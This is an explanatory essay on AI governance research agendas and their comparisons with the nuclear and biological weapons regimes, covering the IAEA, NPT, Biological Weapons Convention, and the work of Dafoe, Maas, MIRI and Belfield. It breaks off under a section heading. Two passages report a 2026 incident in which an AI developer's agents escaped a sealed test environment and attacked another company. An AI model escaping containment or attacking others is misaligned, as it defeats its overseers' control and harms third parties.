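# AI Governance Research Agendas and the Comparison with Nuclear and Biological Regimes

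## Nuclear and biological rules, and how an argument from them to AI works

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the academic study of them. Since about 2018, researchers in the field have written agendas of questions it should study. Many of these researchers have looked for models in nuclear technology and biology, where governments have decades of practice in handling dangerous science. A *regime* is the treaties, agencies, rules and habits that together govern one such matter between states.

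*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models of the day. Some writers, including Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 scholarly works, use the term only for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. If the year's leading model is harmless, it counts as frontier AI only under the first definition, which is easier to apply. *Compute* is the chips and processing that developers use to train a model and later to run it. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model and needs only enough compute to run it.

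A technology is *dual-use* if people can use it for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and it is a *general-purpose technology* if most of the economy uses it, as with electricity. People usually describe AI as both. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but few businesses handle it.

### The nuclear regime

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 29 July 1957, when its Statute came into force, as the IAEA's *Ten Years Old* recounts. Article II of the Statute gives the Agency two tasks that are slightly in tension. It is to spread the benefits of atomic energy "throughout the world", and it is to ensure, so far as it can, that none of its help serves a military purpose. To promote atomic energy, the Agency was to supply materials, equipment and expertise. The founders also provided for members to deposit fissionable material, which the Agency would store, guard and pass on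 to other members' approved projects. To keep that help peaceful, they gave the Agency *safeguards*, the accounting and inspection measures that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that fall under safeguards. If they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who sends the report to the Agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to fix the breach and informs every member, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off assistance and ask the state to return materials it was given, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's rights. The Agency cannot fine anyone or use force, so any harsher measures are up to the Security Council.

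The Statute is a limited model to copy because its inspectors have power over only the Agency's own projects and whatever else states have asked it to cover, and it does not by itself require any state to ask. Most states accepted that duty through a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. *Nonproliferation* means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more holders.

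The NPT is a bargain between two classes of state, and a date separates them. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The terms, as they stand in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, run as follows:

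- The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand weapons to anyone or help others to make them (Article I).
- The other parties promise not to acquire weapons (Article II), and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III).
- All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it agree to do so (Article IV).
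- All parties, the armed ones included, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (Article X). Only states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, and they have long objected to this.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares the spread of nuclear weapons with what people expected at the time. President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s. Ten have ever had it, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. The other nine held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to AFP's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). India,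 Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The bargain is under strain. In May 2026 its 191 parties ended a four-week review conference without agreement, the third failure in a row, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran, a party, has kept IAEA inspectors out of the sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

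Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. The last of these, New START, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, compared with around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War. It also had thorough *verification*, meaning checks by other parties that a state is keeping an agreement. The two governments sent inspectors to each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, and over 15 years they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapons movements, according to experts quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. President Trump wants China in any new deal. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* explains that China refuses because it has an estimated 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the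 United States and Russia.

National regulators oversee nuclear power stations. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. These regulators exist mainly to prevent accidents. They are set up under domestic law, so a government can create one without a rival country's consent.

### The biological regime

For biological weapons, states chose a complete ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, and no privileged group of states may keep them. Whether work is lawful depends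 largely on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow a deadly microbe to make a vaccine, and governments may run biodefence programmes.

The Biological Weapons Convention has "no formal verification regime", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington arms-control group, and nobody inspects its parties. They are meant to build confidence through voluntary measures such as consultation. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI, according to a United Nations (2025) background paper. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 about supposed weapons work in Ukraine, but the Council opened no investigation. doc.surf's *Biological Weapons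 Convention*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists that complaint and the two notable violations, by the Soviet Union and by Iraq under the Ba'ath party.

Separate rules cover laboratory accidents. Biologists match containment to hazard using four biosafety levels, and American guidelines on genetic engineering go back to a 1975 conference of scientists at Asilomar, California. There is also oversight of experiments whose results could themselves do harm, such as work that makes a virus spread more easily. Funders and research institutions review these proposals before the work starts, and can refuse them or attach conditions. The US government has exercised this oversight mainly through federal grant money, so it has less control over privately funded work.

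| Instrument | What it restricts | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA safeguards | Spread of nuclear weapons; diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use | IAEA inspectors, in states without nuclear weapons | Report to the Board and the Security Council; loss of assistance; possible suspension from the Agency |
| New START (expired February 2026) | Deployed US and Russian strategic warheads and their delivery systems | Each side's inspectors, plus notifications | Protest; suspension or withdrawal by the other side |
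| National power-plant regulation | Building and running reactors | The national regulator | Fines, shutdown or loss of licence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons | No standing inspectorate | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council |
| Laboratory biosafety rules | Handling of hazardous organisms | Institutions, funders and, in some countries, state inspectors | A halt to the work; loss of funding; legal penalties where the rules are law |
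| Review of dangerous research | Experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful | Funders and institutions | Refusal or withdrawal of funding |

The two regimes differ partly for physical reasons. The mass of a few kilograms of stored plutonium stays the same, so an inspector can weigh it again the next year. An inspector learns very little from counting vials of bacteria, because a single vial can be used to grow any amount.

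### How an argument by analogy works

To argue by analogy is to reason from a *source case* that people know well to a *target case* that they know less well. The two share some features. The source case has a further feature, and the arguer infers that the target case has it too. Laid out in steps:

1. The source case has features A and B.
2. The source case also has feature C.
3. The target case has features A and B.
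4. So the target case probably has feature C.

Resemblance alone does not justify step 4. Suppose two houses have the same builder and the same colour of front door, and the first has bad wiring. The shared builder is some reason to worry about the second house, but the shared door colour is not. A good argument therefore needs a premise that the four steps leave out, that A and B helped cause C in the source case. The target case must also contain nothing that would break this connection.

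One of the most common arguments from nuclear history to AI follows this pattern. Uranium is scarce and countable, and controlling it slowed the spread of the bomb. The advanced chips that train AI models are also scarce and countable, so controlling them would slow the spread of dangerous AI. Hatz finds versions of this argument in several proposals and attributes the fullest version to Sastry and colleagues (2024), who stress that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

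The word "scarce" applies to only some nuclear material. Many countries can buy natural uranium, which is mined and which the IAEA's Statute classes as "source material". What the Statute calls "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, is scarce because making it takes a large and expensive plant. The AI equivalent would be the specialised processors in data centres, not the chips in phones and washing machines, and with that restriction the two cases are reasonably similar.

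The claim that control slowed the bomb's spread is plausible but hard to prove. Kennedy's forecast failed, and any state that wanted a bomb had to get the material somehow. But Hatz notes that even scholars who use the nuclear precedent worry about a sample of one and the lack of any counterfactual. Security guarantees also played a part, because many states under American or Soviet protection had less need of their own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's account, trace the NPT to the superpowers' shared interest in limiting the spread once each could destroy the other. If politics was the main reason the bomb spread slowly, a register of chips would achieve less than the analogy suggests.

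The argument, though, depends mainly on a premise that people seldom state, which is that whoever lacks the counted thing lacks the dangerous thing. This is true of nuclear bombs, because every bomb contains its own fissile material, and a spy who steals a perfect blueprint still has to find some. Vermeer makes much the same point about policy. Once nuclear secrets had leaked, nobody could recall them, and a determined research programme could rediscover them anyway, so nonproliferation efforts concentrated on physical things governments could monitor: material, tests and delivery systems. He concludes that if AI has no comparable physical asset, the nuclear model will be of limited use.

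Chips are a good candidate for that asset at the training stage, since training a frontier model requires a great many of them. They are a much weaker candidate afterwards, because a finished model is a file, and a thief who copies the weights avoids the expense of training. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues accept this limit, acknowledging that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for a detector to find. Control over chips would still constrain a thief somewhat, because running a very large number of copies takes a very large number of chips. It could therefore limit how many groups are able to train a frontier model, but it would do much less to limit how many possess one.

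An obvious fix is to require developers to keep their weights secret, but Vermeer's example of controlling something non-physical is less encouraging. For about two decades, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The controls probably slowed its global spread, but motivated users still got it, and the government largely dismantled the restrictions within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. A file of model weights looks much more like an encryption program than like a kilogram of enriched uranium. Two people can therefore reach opposite forecasts about the same AI system if one considers its chips and the other its weights.

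Vermeer argues that nuclear-style governance might suit AI if AI poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources "to acquire and use", and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Researchers can then investigate whether AI meets each condition. Stolen weights complicate the second, because a thief can acquire a model without the resources needed to train it.

The same form of argument can also support a warning. States banned biological weapons without providing for inspection, and the Soviet Union joined the ban and broke it. One could argue by analogy that a promise not to build certain AI systems would also be broken if no outside body checked compliance. The lack of outside checks, which the two cases share, plausibly helped the Soviet violations continue.

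Hatz's main finding is that many writers use nuclear history for something more modest than a blueprint. Some take a vocabulary from it, such as the theory of deterrence. Others take cautionary tales, often the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Others use it to show that serious people once discussed very ambitious schemes, so that ambitious schemes for AI look less outlandish. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and Hatz is right that critics who only list the differences often miss this. Still, a vocabulary or a cautionary tale is not evidence that a borrowed institution would work. Anyone who proposes an inspectorate for AI because the IAEA has one needs the whole argument, including the unstated premise that the two technologies are alike in the relevant ways.

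### Who makes the comparison today

Laboratory heads, officials and scholars all compare AI with nuclear technology, but for different purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an international body like the IAEA to oversee AI, as Vermeer records. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both American government examples come from a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy outlet, which judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over more than fifty others. Altman and the commission drew nearly opposite advice from the same decades of history because he was thinking of nuclear inspections and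 the commission was thinking of the effort to build the bomb.

The War on the Rocks article is a careful 2026 example of arguing from nuclear weapons to AI. It compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release models. It notes that one of those heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, objects to such power and in June 2026 called for government intervention to stop the deployment of risky models. The article also borrows "surety", the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, and applies it to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. It concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for warheads, which armies keep under guard, than for AI models, which companies make money by distributing.

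## What the research agendas ask and what they propose

A research agenda sets out which questions a field should study, how they fit together and why they matter. One of the first for AI governance was *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe published at Oxford in August 2018. Dafoe (2018) complained that scholars were giving AI "negligible" attention while governments and firms were asking for advice. The agenda's 53 pages consist mainly of questions for those scholars to work on.

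Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as the search for global norms, policies and institutions that make it most likely that people will build and use advanced AI beneficially. This is narrower than the everyday sense of AI governance, which would include a city's rules on police use of facial recognition. Those rules fall outside Dafoe's definition because they are not global and the software is not especially advanced. A footnote defines "advanced AI" as systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018. *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe 2020) repeats the footnote but changes the year to 2020, so the threshold depends on when the definition was written.

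The 2018 agenda opens with a scenario. Suppose that a year from now a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. The areas might include cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. What should the laboratory do, and what should its government and its rivals do? Dafoe wants researchers to prepare advice for that moment, and he names four catastrophes that the advice should help to avoid:

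- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, possibly a nuclear one, or speed up a crisis beyond human control.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
- Competition could force everyone to give up things they value, a little at a time, in order to keep up. He calls this value erosion.

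Dafoe treats all four as *externalities*, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The textbook example is factory smoke, and the textbook remedy is an institution, such as a tax or a regulator, that makes the factory owner bear the cost. He claims that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. It is easy to accept that institutions are necessary, but whether they are sufficient depends on how hard AI safety is, and Dafoe leaves that open. On his easiest assumption, developers could reliably prevent catastrophe for 1–10% of what a system costs to develop, and on a middle assumption for 10–100%. On the hardest, safety costs more than the system itself, and he compares the job to landing on the moon without a test launch. Then even an excellent institution could do little except order developers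 to stop.

He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme stakes first, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community", a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. He therefore concentrates on extreme risks, but adds that he is not necessarily claiming that they are likely or that they matter most. He dwells on risks more than on opportunities because risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and people dislike losses more than they like gains. His focus on extreme risks leaves gaps, such as discrimination by hiring or sentencing software, which already worried many people in 2018 but has no heading in his table of contents.

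### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorts his questions into three clusters and compares the field to building a new city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to facts about the materials, such as the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan they might all accept.

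The first technical question is how fast AI could improve. If it improved suddenly at most tasks at once, there would be little point in working out which dangerous ability will come first, and governments would get little warning. Dafoe uses a formula to show how such a jump could happen. If progress depends on three inputs and the scarcest one sets the limit, then progress = min(X, Y, Z). When X is 0 and Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. If X then rises to 1, progress jumps to 1 while Y and Z stay the same. Flight, for example, had to wait for a good enough engine. A regulator who watched only the results would see little change before the jump, so measuring the inputs as well might give some warning.

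He therefore asks whether researchers can measure the inputs to AI progress: compute, talent, data, insight and money. Compute already looked promising. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over five years. Any plan to count chips as inspectors count uranium depends on measurements like this one. It also depends on whether outsiders could recognise a safe AI system without learning the developer's secrets, which the agenda lists as another question.

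Dafoe's section on AI politics begins with domestic questions. Autonomous weapons could help a dictator by removing the need for the consent of soldiers and officers, which has historically been one check on leaders. AI could also displace workers and reduce labour's share of national income. Dafoe considers these questions generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons broadly across subjects, arrives within ten years.

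Dafoe's international questions are largely about races. He finds it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, because a leader who is barely ahead could lose the lead by being cautious. But he asks whether this conclusion is robust, and cites a model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, the leader has a safety argument for keeping its technology from others, which is the logic of nonproliferation. If Hörner's pattern holds for AI, withholding technology could intensify the race.

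The ideal-governance cluster concerns what states would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe finds a tension between the principles of security and autonomy. For security, he thinks the world may need centralised control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects by someone able to shut them down. Whoever holds such power could abuse it, so he also lists the usual protections, such as free elections, independent courts and federalism. He admits that this is the least developed part of the document. He says earlier that it will discuss the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon", a single dominant power, but it never mentions one.

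### From norms to institutions

Dafoe comes closest to a programme of action when he considers how to avoid or end an AI race. He ranks the political remedies from the least to the most formal:

- *Norms* are shared expectations of conduct that hold without legal force. States roughly understand which visible actions others will not accept and how they will respond. Norms can arise without explicit consent, but they tend to be crude.
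- *Soft-law agreements* put the expectations in writing without making them legally binding.
- *Treaties* make them binding. A well-specified agreement or treaty can be more effective than a norm, but it takes more cooperation to reach.
- *Institutions* add a permanent staff who settle unclear cases, check compliance, help with later negotiations and sometimes enforce the rules. His example is the World Trade Organization (WTO).

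He writes that cooperation often begins with norms, proceeds to weak treaties between two states or within a region, and consolidates with institutions. Nuclear history did not follow this order. The most ambitious institution was proposed first, in the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, and the IAEA began work thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. In biology, states agreed to a treaty in the 1970s but have still not created an inspectorate. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to the order in which states will adopt proposals, though it is useful for sorting them.

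Dafoe also conjectures that agreement is more likely when the parties see a strong interest in it, have some trust in each other, agree on what compliance means, and can verify it easily, publicly and quickly. It also helps if cheating brings little gain and does not ruin the other side. Ruin is less likely when the "breakout time", the interval between breaking the rules and having the dangerous capability, is long. He thinks AI is worse than other fields for defining compliance, verifying it, and limiting both the gain and the harm from cheating. In AI's favor, he cites the chance that states will come to fear extinction, and the relations between China and the West, which he calls relatively cooperative by the standards of past arms races. He also hopes for technical inventions that make verification easier, and he urges researchers to start on them now.

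He then describes four kinds of international body that could restrain the race. The mildest would set safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe calls this one "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", which is the closest the document comes to recommending an institution. A stronger "WTO" or "IAEA" body would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. A third kind would enforce the rules with its own power. The strongest would hold a monopoly on strategic AI and control the dangerous materials itself, as the Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed in 1946 would have done.

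The WTO and the IAEA fit awkwardly under one label because their enforcement powers differ. The WTO can authorise a member to retaliate against another that breaks the trade rules, while the IAEA leaves sanctions to others. An "IAEA for AI" that matched Dafoe's description would therefore need stronger enforcement powers than the IAEA has.

On everything beyond the standards agency, Dafoe asks questions, such as whether great powers would give up enough of their own power and how anyone could build a world authority that does not become tyrannical. He suggests looking for answers in the failure of the Baruch Plan and in the arms-control efforts that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Elsewhere he asks what might start an AI race, as Einstein and Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt helped to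 start the American bomb project. He lists nuclear arms races, electrification and industrialisation as possible precedents, and asks how each fails as an analogy. Biology is much less prominent, and appears, for example, in a remark that public opinion led to bans on genetically modified organisms.

### Why Dafoe distrusts blueprints

In the 2020 essay, Dafoe predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead "is almost guaranteed to fail". He bases this on the history of nuclear control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945–46, the outcome depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, such as espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the characters of a few men. In Dafoe's telling, the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal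 Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

Dafoe concludes that the field should train experts who can adapt to events and who have the trust of people in power. The history only partly supports him. The American planners of 1946 had some of the world's best nuclear experts, with access to the government, and the plan still failed. He could reply that the government chose the wrong advocate. But perhaps no advocate would have persuaded Stalin to forgo the bomb while the United States had one, in which case training experts would not have helped.

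Much earlier work on AI risk concerned accidents, which a more careful developer could have prevented, and misuse, which has an obvious culprit. Dafoe's essay adds *structural risk*, where nobody in particular is at fault. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to name one person who could have prevented them. Inspections like those in the nuclear regime need an identifiable rule-breaker. They could catch a state that secretly trains a forbidden model, but they would do nothing about a slow loss of privacy to which every company contributes.

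Dafoe widened the subject again in *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, a chapter he wrote for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in May 2022. He discusses self-driving cars, social media and racial bias in the software that predicts reoffending. He reports the mathematical result that, if two groups have different true crime rates and the software is imperfect, its false positive rate, false negative rate or calibration must differ between the groups. Society therefore has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before any institution can enforce it.

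The chapter gives a practical test for any existing or proposed institution. Dafoe asks whether it covers the right territory and subject for the problem, legitimately represents the people affected, has the technical and organisational competence, and can change people's material incentives. The test works well on models borrowed from other fields. The IAEA, for example, covers most of the world and can run inspections, but its subject and expertise are nuclear, and it has little power over incentives.

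He also summarises six reasons, from a 2021 paper he wrote with Waqar Zaidi, why military AI will probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons:

- It is harder to separate dangerous uses from beneficial ones.
- General advances in AI have far more civilian value.
- AI assets and innovation are spread much more widely around the world.
- People find the risks of nuclear weapons easier to understand.
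- A missile test is easier to verify than the use of a cyber-weapon, and nuclear fuel and centrifuges are easier to control.
- Extra nuclear weapons soon stop being useful, while better AI may keep bringing strategic advantages.

One piece of evidence for the last reason is out of date. Dafoe argues that a 300th warhead adds little, and that this is why China had kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. China now has an estimated 600. Its leaders may see more value in extra warheads than he supposed, or conditions may have changed. AI may still reward racing more than warheads do, but China's arsenal no longer supports that claim.

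Dafoe uses auction theory to estimate how much danger two racing states would accept. In the model, two players raise the level of risk until one gives way, and both bear the resulting risk. In the textbook case, each player's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2. The players' expected losses then total 1/3, or 1/6 each, which is one third of the prize's average value. Dafoe infers that if a leader thinks winning the AI race would be as good as a nuclear war would be bad, that leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

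The arithmetic is right, but "up to" is misleading because one third is an average, and a player who values the prize unusually highly will accept more risk. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model, because leaders can be overconfident, care about honour or fail to understand the game. The figure is best read as showing that even rational leaders might accept an appalling risk, not as an estimate of what any government would do.

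### Later agendas and the move towards recommendations

Matthijs Maas surveyed the field for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, in *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023). He divides the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that recommends policies. The recommendations include pauses in AI development, licensing, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on inputs such as chips, joint international research centres and new treaties or agencies. Maas collected them from other writers and warns that listing one does not mean endorsing it. He finds that the literature is better organised on the problem than on concrete proposals, and he estimates that his survey covers at best about 70% of the work on many topics.

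His very long list of historical cases includes the number of states that could have pursued a bomb, which the usual nuclear anecdotes leave out. Of 74 states that decided to build or use nuclear reactors, 69 were at some time potentially able to pursue a bomb. Ten of those 69, about one in seven, got one, and another seven started a programme and abandoned it. These figures fit the view that nonproliferation worked, but they don't establish why.

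Maas also makes more use of biology than Dafoe did. He points out that biological weapons have spread surprisingly little. The programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all ran into serious problems, even though some of the techniques had been published. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and cannot easily write down. The same obstacle may slow a group that tries to train a frontier model from published papers, but it would do much less to stop a thief who has the finished weights.

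Maas's lists also show that the same case can support different conclusions. Maas places the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering among both the mixed results of scientific self-regulation and the successes, and counts nuclear secrecy as a success during the early development of the bomb but a failure for much of the Cold War. Since the lists contain a precedent for almost any policy, having a precedent is weak evidence for a policy.

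*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) addresses the technical side of the field. Its 33 authors include Ben Garfinkel and Robert Trager, whom Dafoe had thanked for help in 2018, and Andrew Trask, whose idea of detecting crime in encrypted data Dafoe had cited as a way to reconcile surveillance with privacy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, is much blunter. It began with technical research on AI safety and is now mainly concerned with extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI recommends that humanity not build AI systems that could lead to extinction until there is justified confidence in a good outcome. It puts this recommendation before its research questions, which include how likely a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is, how to make it more stable and what part agreements could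 play in it. In such a regime, states would hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In his Handbook chapter, Dafoe had mentioned using force to end a race only to warn that it could be as risky as the race itself.

| Work | Risks in view | Institutions, norms and standards | Nuclear or biological cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | Totalitarianism, great-power war, misaligned AI, value erosion | Close to a recommendation: an international agency for safety standards. Questions: norms and treaties against racing; bodies to verify, enforce or control | IAEA, Baruch Plan, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; very little biology |
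| Dafoe, 2020 | Structural risks as well as accidents and misuse | Recommendation: train adaptable experts and win them access to power. Question: how to control AI internationally | The negotiations of 1945–46 |
| Dafoe, Handbook chapter | The four risks of 2018, with more on inequality | Recommendation: a broad field that works on present and future problems together. Questions: which institutions fit which problem; what outside bodies could do about a race | Six contrasts with nuclear weapons |
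| Maas, 2023 | A wide range, with extreme risks at the centre | Other writers' recommendations: pauses, licensing, input controls, treaties, agencies | Dozens of cases, including nonproliferation, failed bioweapons programmes and Asilomar |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025 | Catastrophe and extinction | Recommendation: build nothing that could cause extinction without justified confidence. Questions: likelihood and stability of mutual sabotage threats; agreements | The sabotage threat resembles nuclear deterrence |

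All five agendas come from one part of the field. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of AI governance research from 2017 to 2026, attributes 42% of the work to the European Union, 36% to North America, 16% to East Asia and 6% to countries of the Global South. The European work concentrates on audits, legal compliance and assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights. East Asian scholars have done more on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and those in the Global South have done more on development and international cooperation. The percentages must be rough, because they add up to 100 without a separate entry for Britain, where Dafoe wrote his agenda. They still suggest that many scholars work on rights and duties to which the Baruch Plan is hardly relevant.

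Countries' readiness to govern frontier AI has also become a research subject in its own right. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The results are not intended as a ranking. This assessment starts from what governments have already put in place, whereas Dafoe's agenda was about what they would need to know.

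In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe treats workers mainly as a source of political pressure. He expects AI to widen inequality, and he asks what the public will demand when jobs disappear and how governments might redistribute the gains. He does not ask what say employees should have when a company brings AI into their workplace. An agenda built around labour would probably start with that question, and would draw on collective bargaining and factory safety law as precedents before nuclear inspections.

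### The questions of 2018, eight years on

Some of Dafoe's questions now have at least partial answers. He asked when states would start to treat AI as a matter of national security, and they began with chips. Dafoe reported in his Handbook chapter that the United States was blocking the Dutch firm ASML from exporting its most advanced chipmaking technology to China, and was likely to spend about $50 billion on its own chip industry. American officials later talked of a new Manhattan Project, in 2024 and 2025.

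He also asked whether AI regulation would become a political cause, as he thought was happening in Europe. By 2023 Maas could list the EU's AI Act (then still under negotiation), an executive order by President Biden and a draft Council of Europe convention. Most of the early results between states were non-binding, including the OECD's principles of 2019, UNESCO's recommendation of 2021 and the G7's guidelines of 2023. Dafoe had expected such weak instruments to come first. But none of the three was an agreement to restrain a race, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7.

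Other parts of the agenda are out of date. In 2018 researchers published most basic AI work openly, and Dafoe asked what might end that. The leading companies now keep much of what they know about training their best models secret. He described AI systems as narrow, and noted that they could not solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models learned to solve those years ago, and one model can now translate, write software and answer questions about biology. Researchers therefore gain less from asking in what order separate narrow abilities will arrive, as Dafoe had warned might happen. Relations between China and the West have also not developed as he hoped. Four years later he described the two separating their supply chains, commerce and research.

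Dafoe thought a few accidents might lead to lawsuits, consumer pressure and regulation, and so give companies the right incentives to build safe systems. He adds in a footnote that this requires recoverable accidents to be likely enough to come before unrecoverable ones. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. That accident was recoverable, but it is too early to know whether it will change companies' incentives enough.

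The standards agency that Dafoe thought feasible still does not exist as an international body with authority over frontier developers. Researchers have also done relatively little on ideal governance. Maas's review spends many pages on lessons from history but has three entries on ethics and political theory. This neglect may do harm because some of the work was easier to do early. Dafoe suggested that people might agree in advance to share the wealth from AI, since nobody yet knew who would end up with it. Such an agreement becomes harder to reach as it becomes clearer which companies and countries are ahead.

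## The case for an international agency with inspectors

*Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 OpenAI post by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies deploy and secure their models. The founders wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what a chatbot is allowed to say, to individual countries. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily following some of the future agency's rules, and that governments then impose them at home.

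The main reason for an international agency is that domestic law has limited reach. A model trained in one country could help someone attack computers in another, so no government can protect its people just by regulating its own companies. A government may also hesitate to regulate them if it suspects foreign companies are racing ahead. It would have less to fear if inspectors it trusted could confirm that those companies faced the same restrictions.

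Two rivals can inspect each other without an agency, as the United States and Russia did under New START, but this becomes unwieldy as more countries join. Twenty countries inspecting one another in pairs would need 190 agreements, while an agency would need only twenty, one with each country.

The argument also requires AI development to be concentrated enough to inspect, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that it is. He expects frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each and then tens of billions, so regulators would deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He also points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is good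 evidence that governments could control who buys the chips, though finding them after delivery is a separate problem. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

### The double mandate

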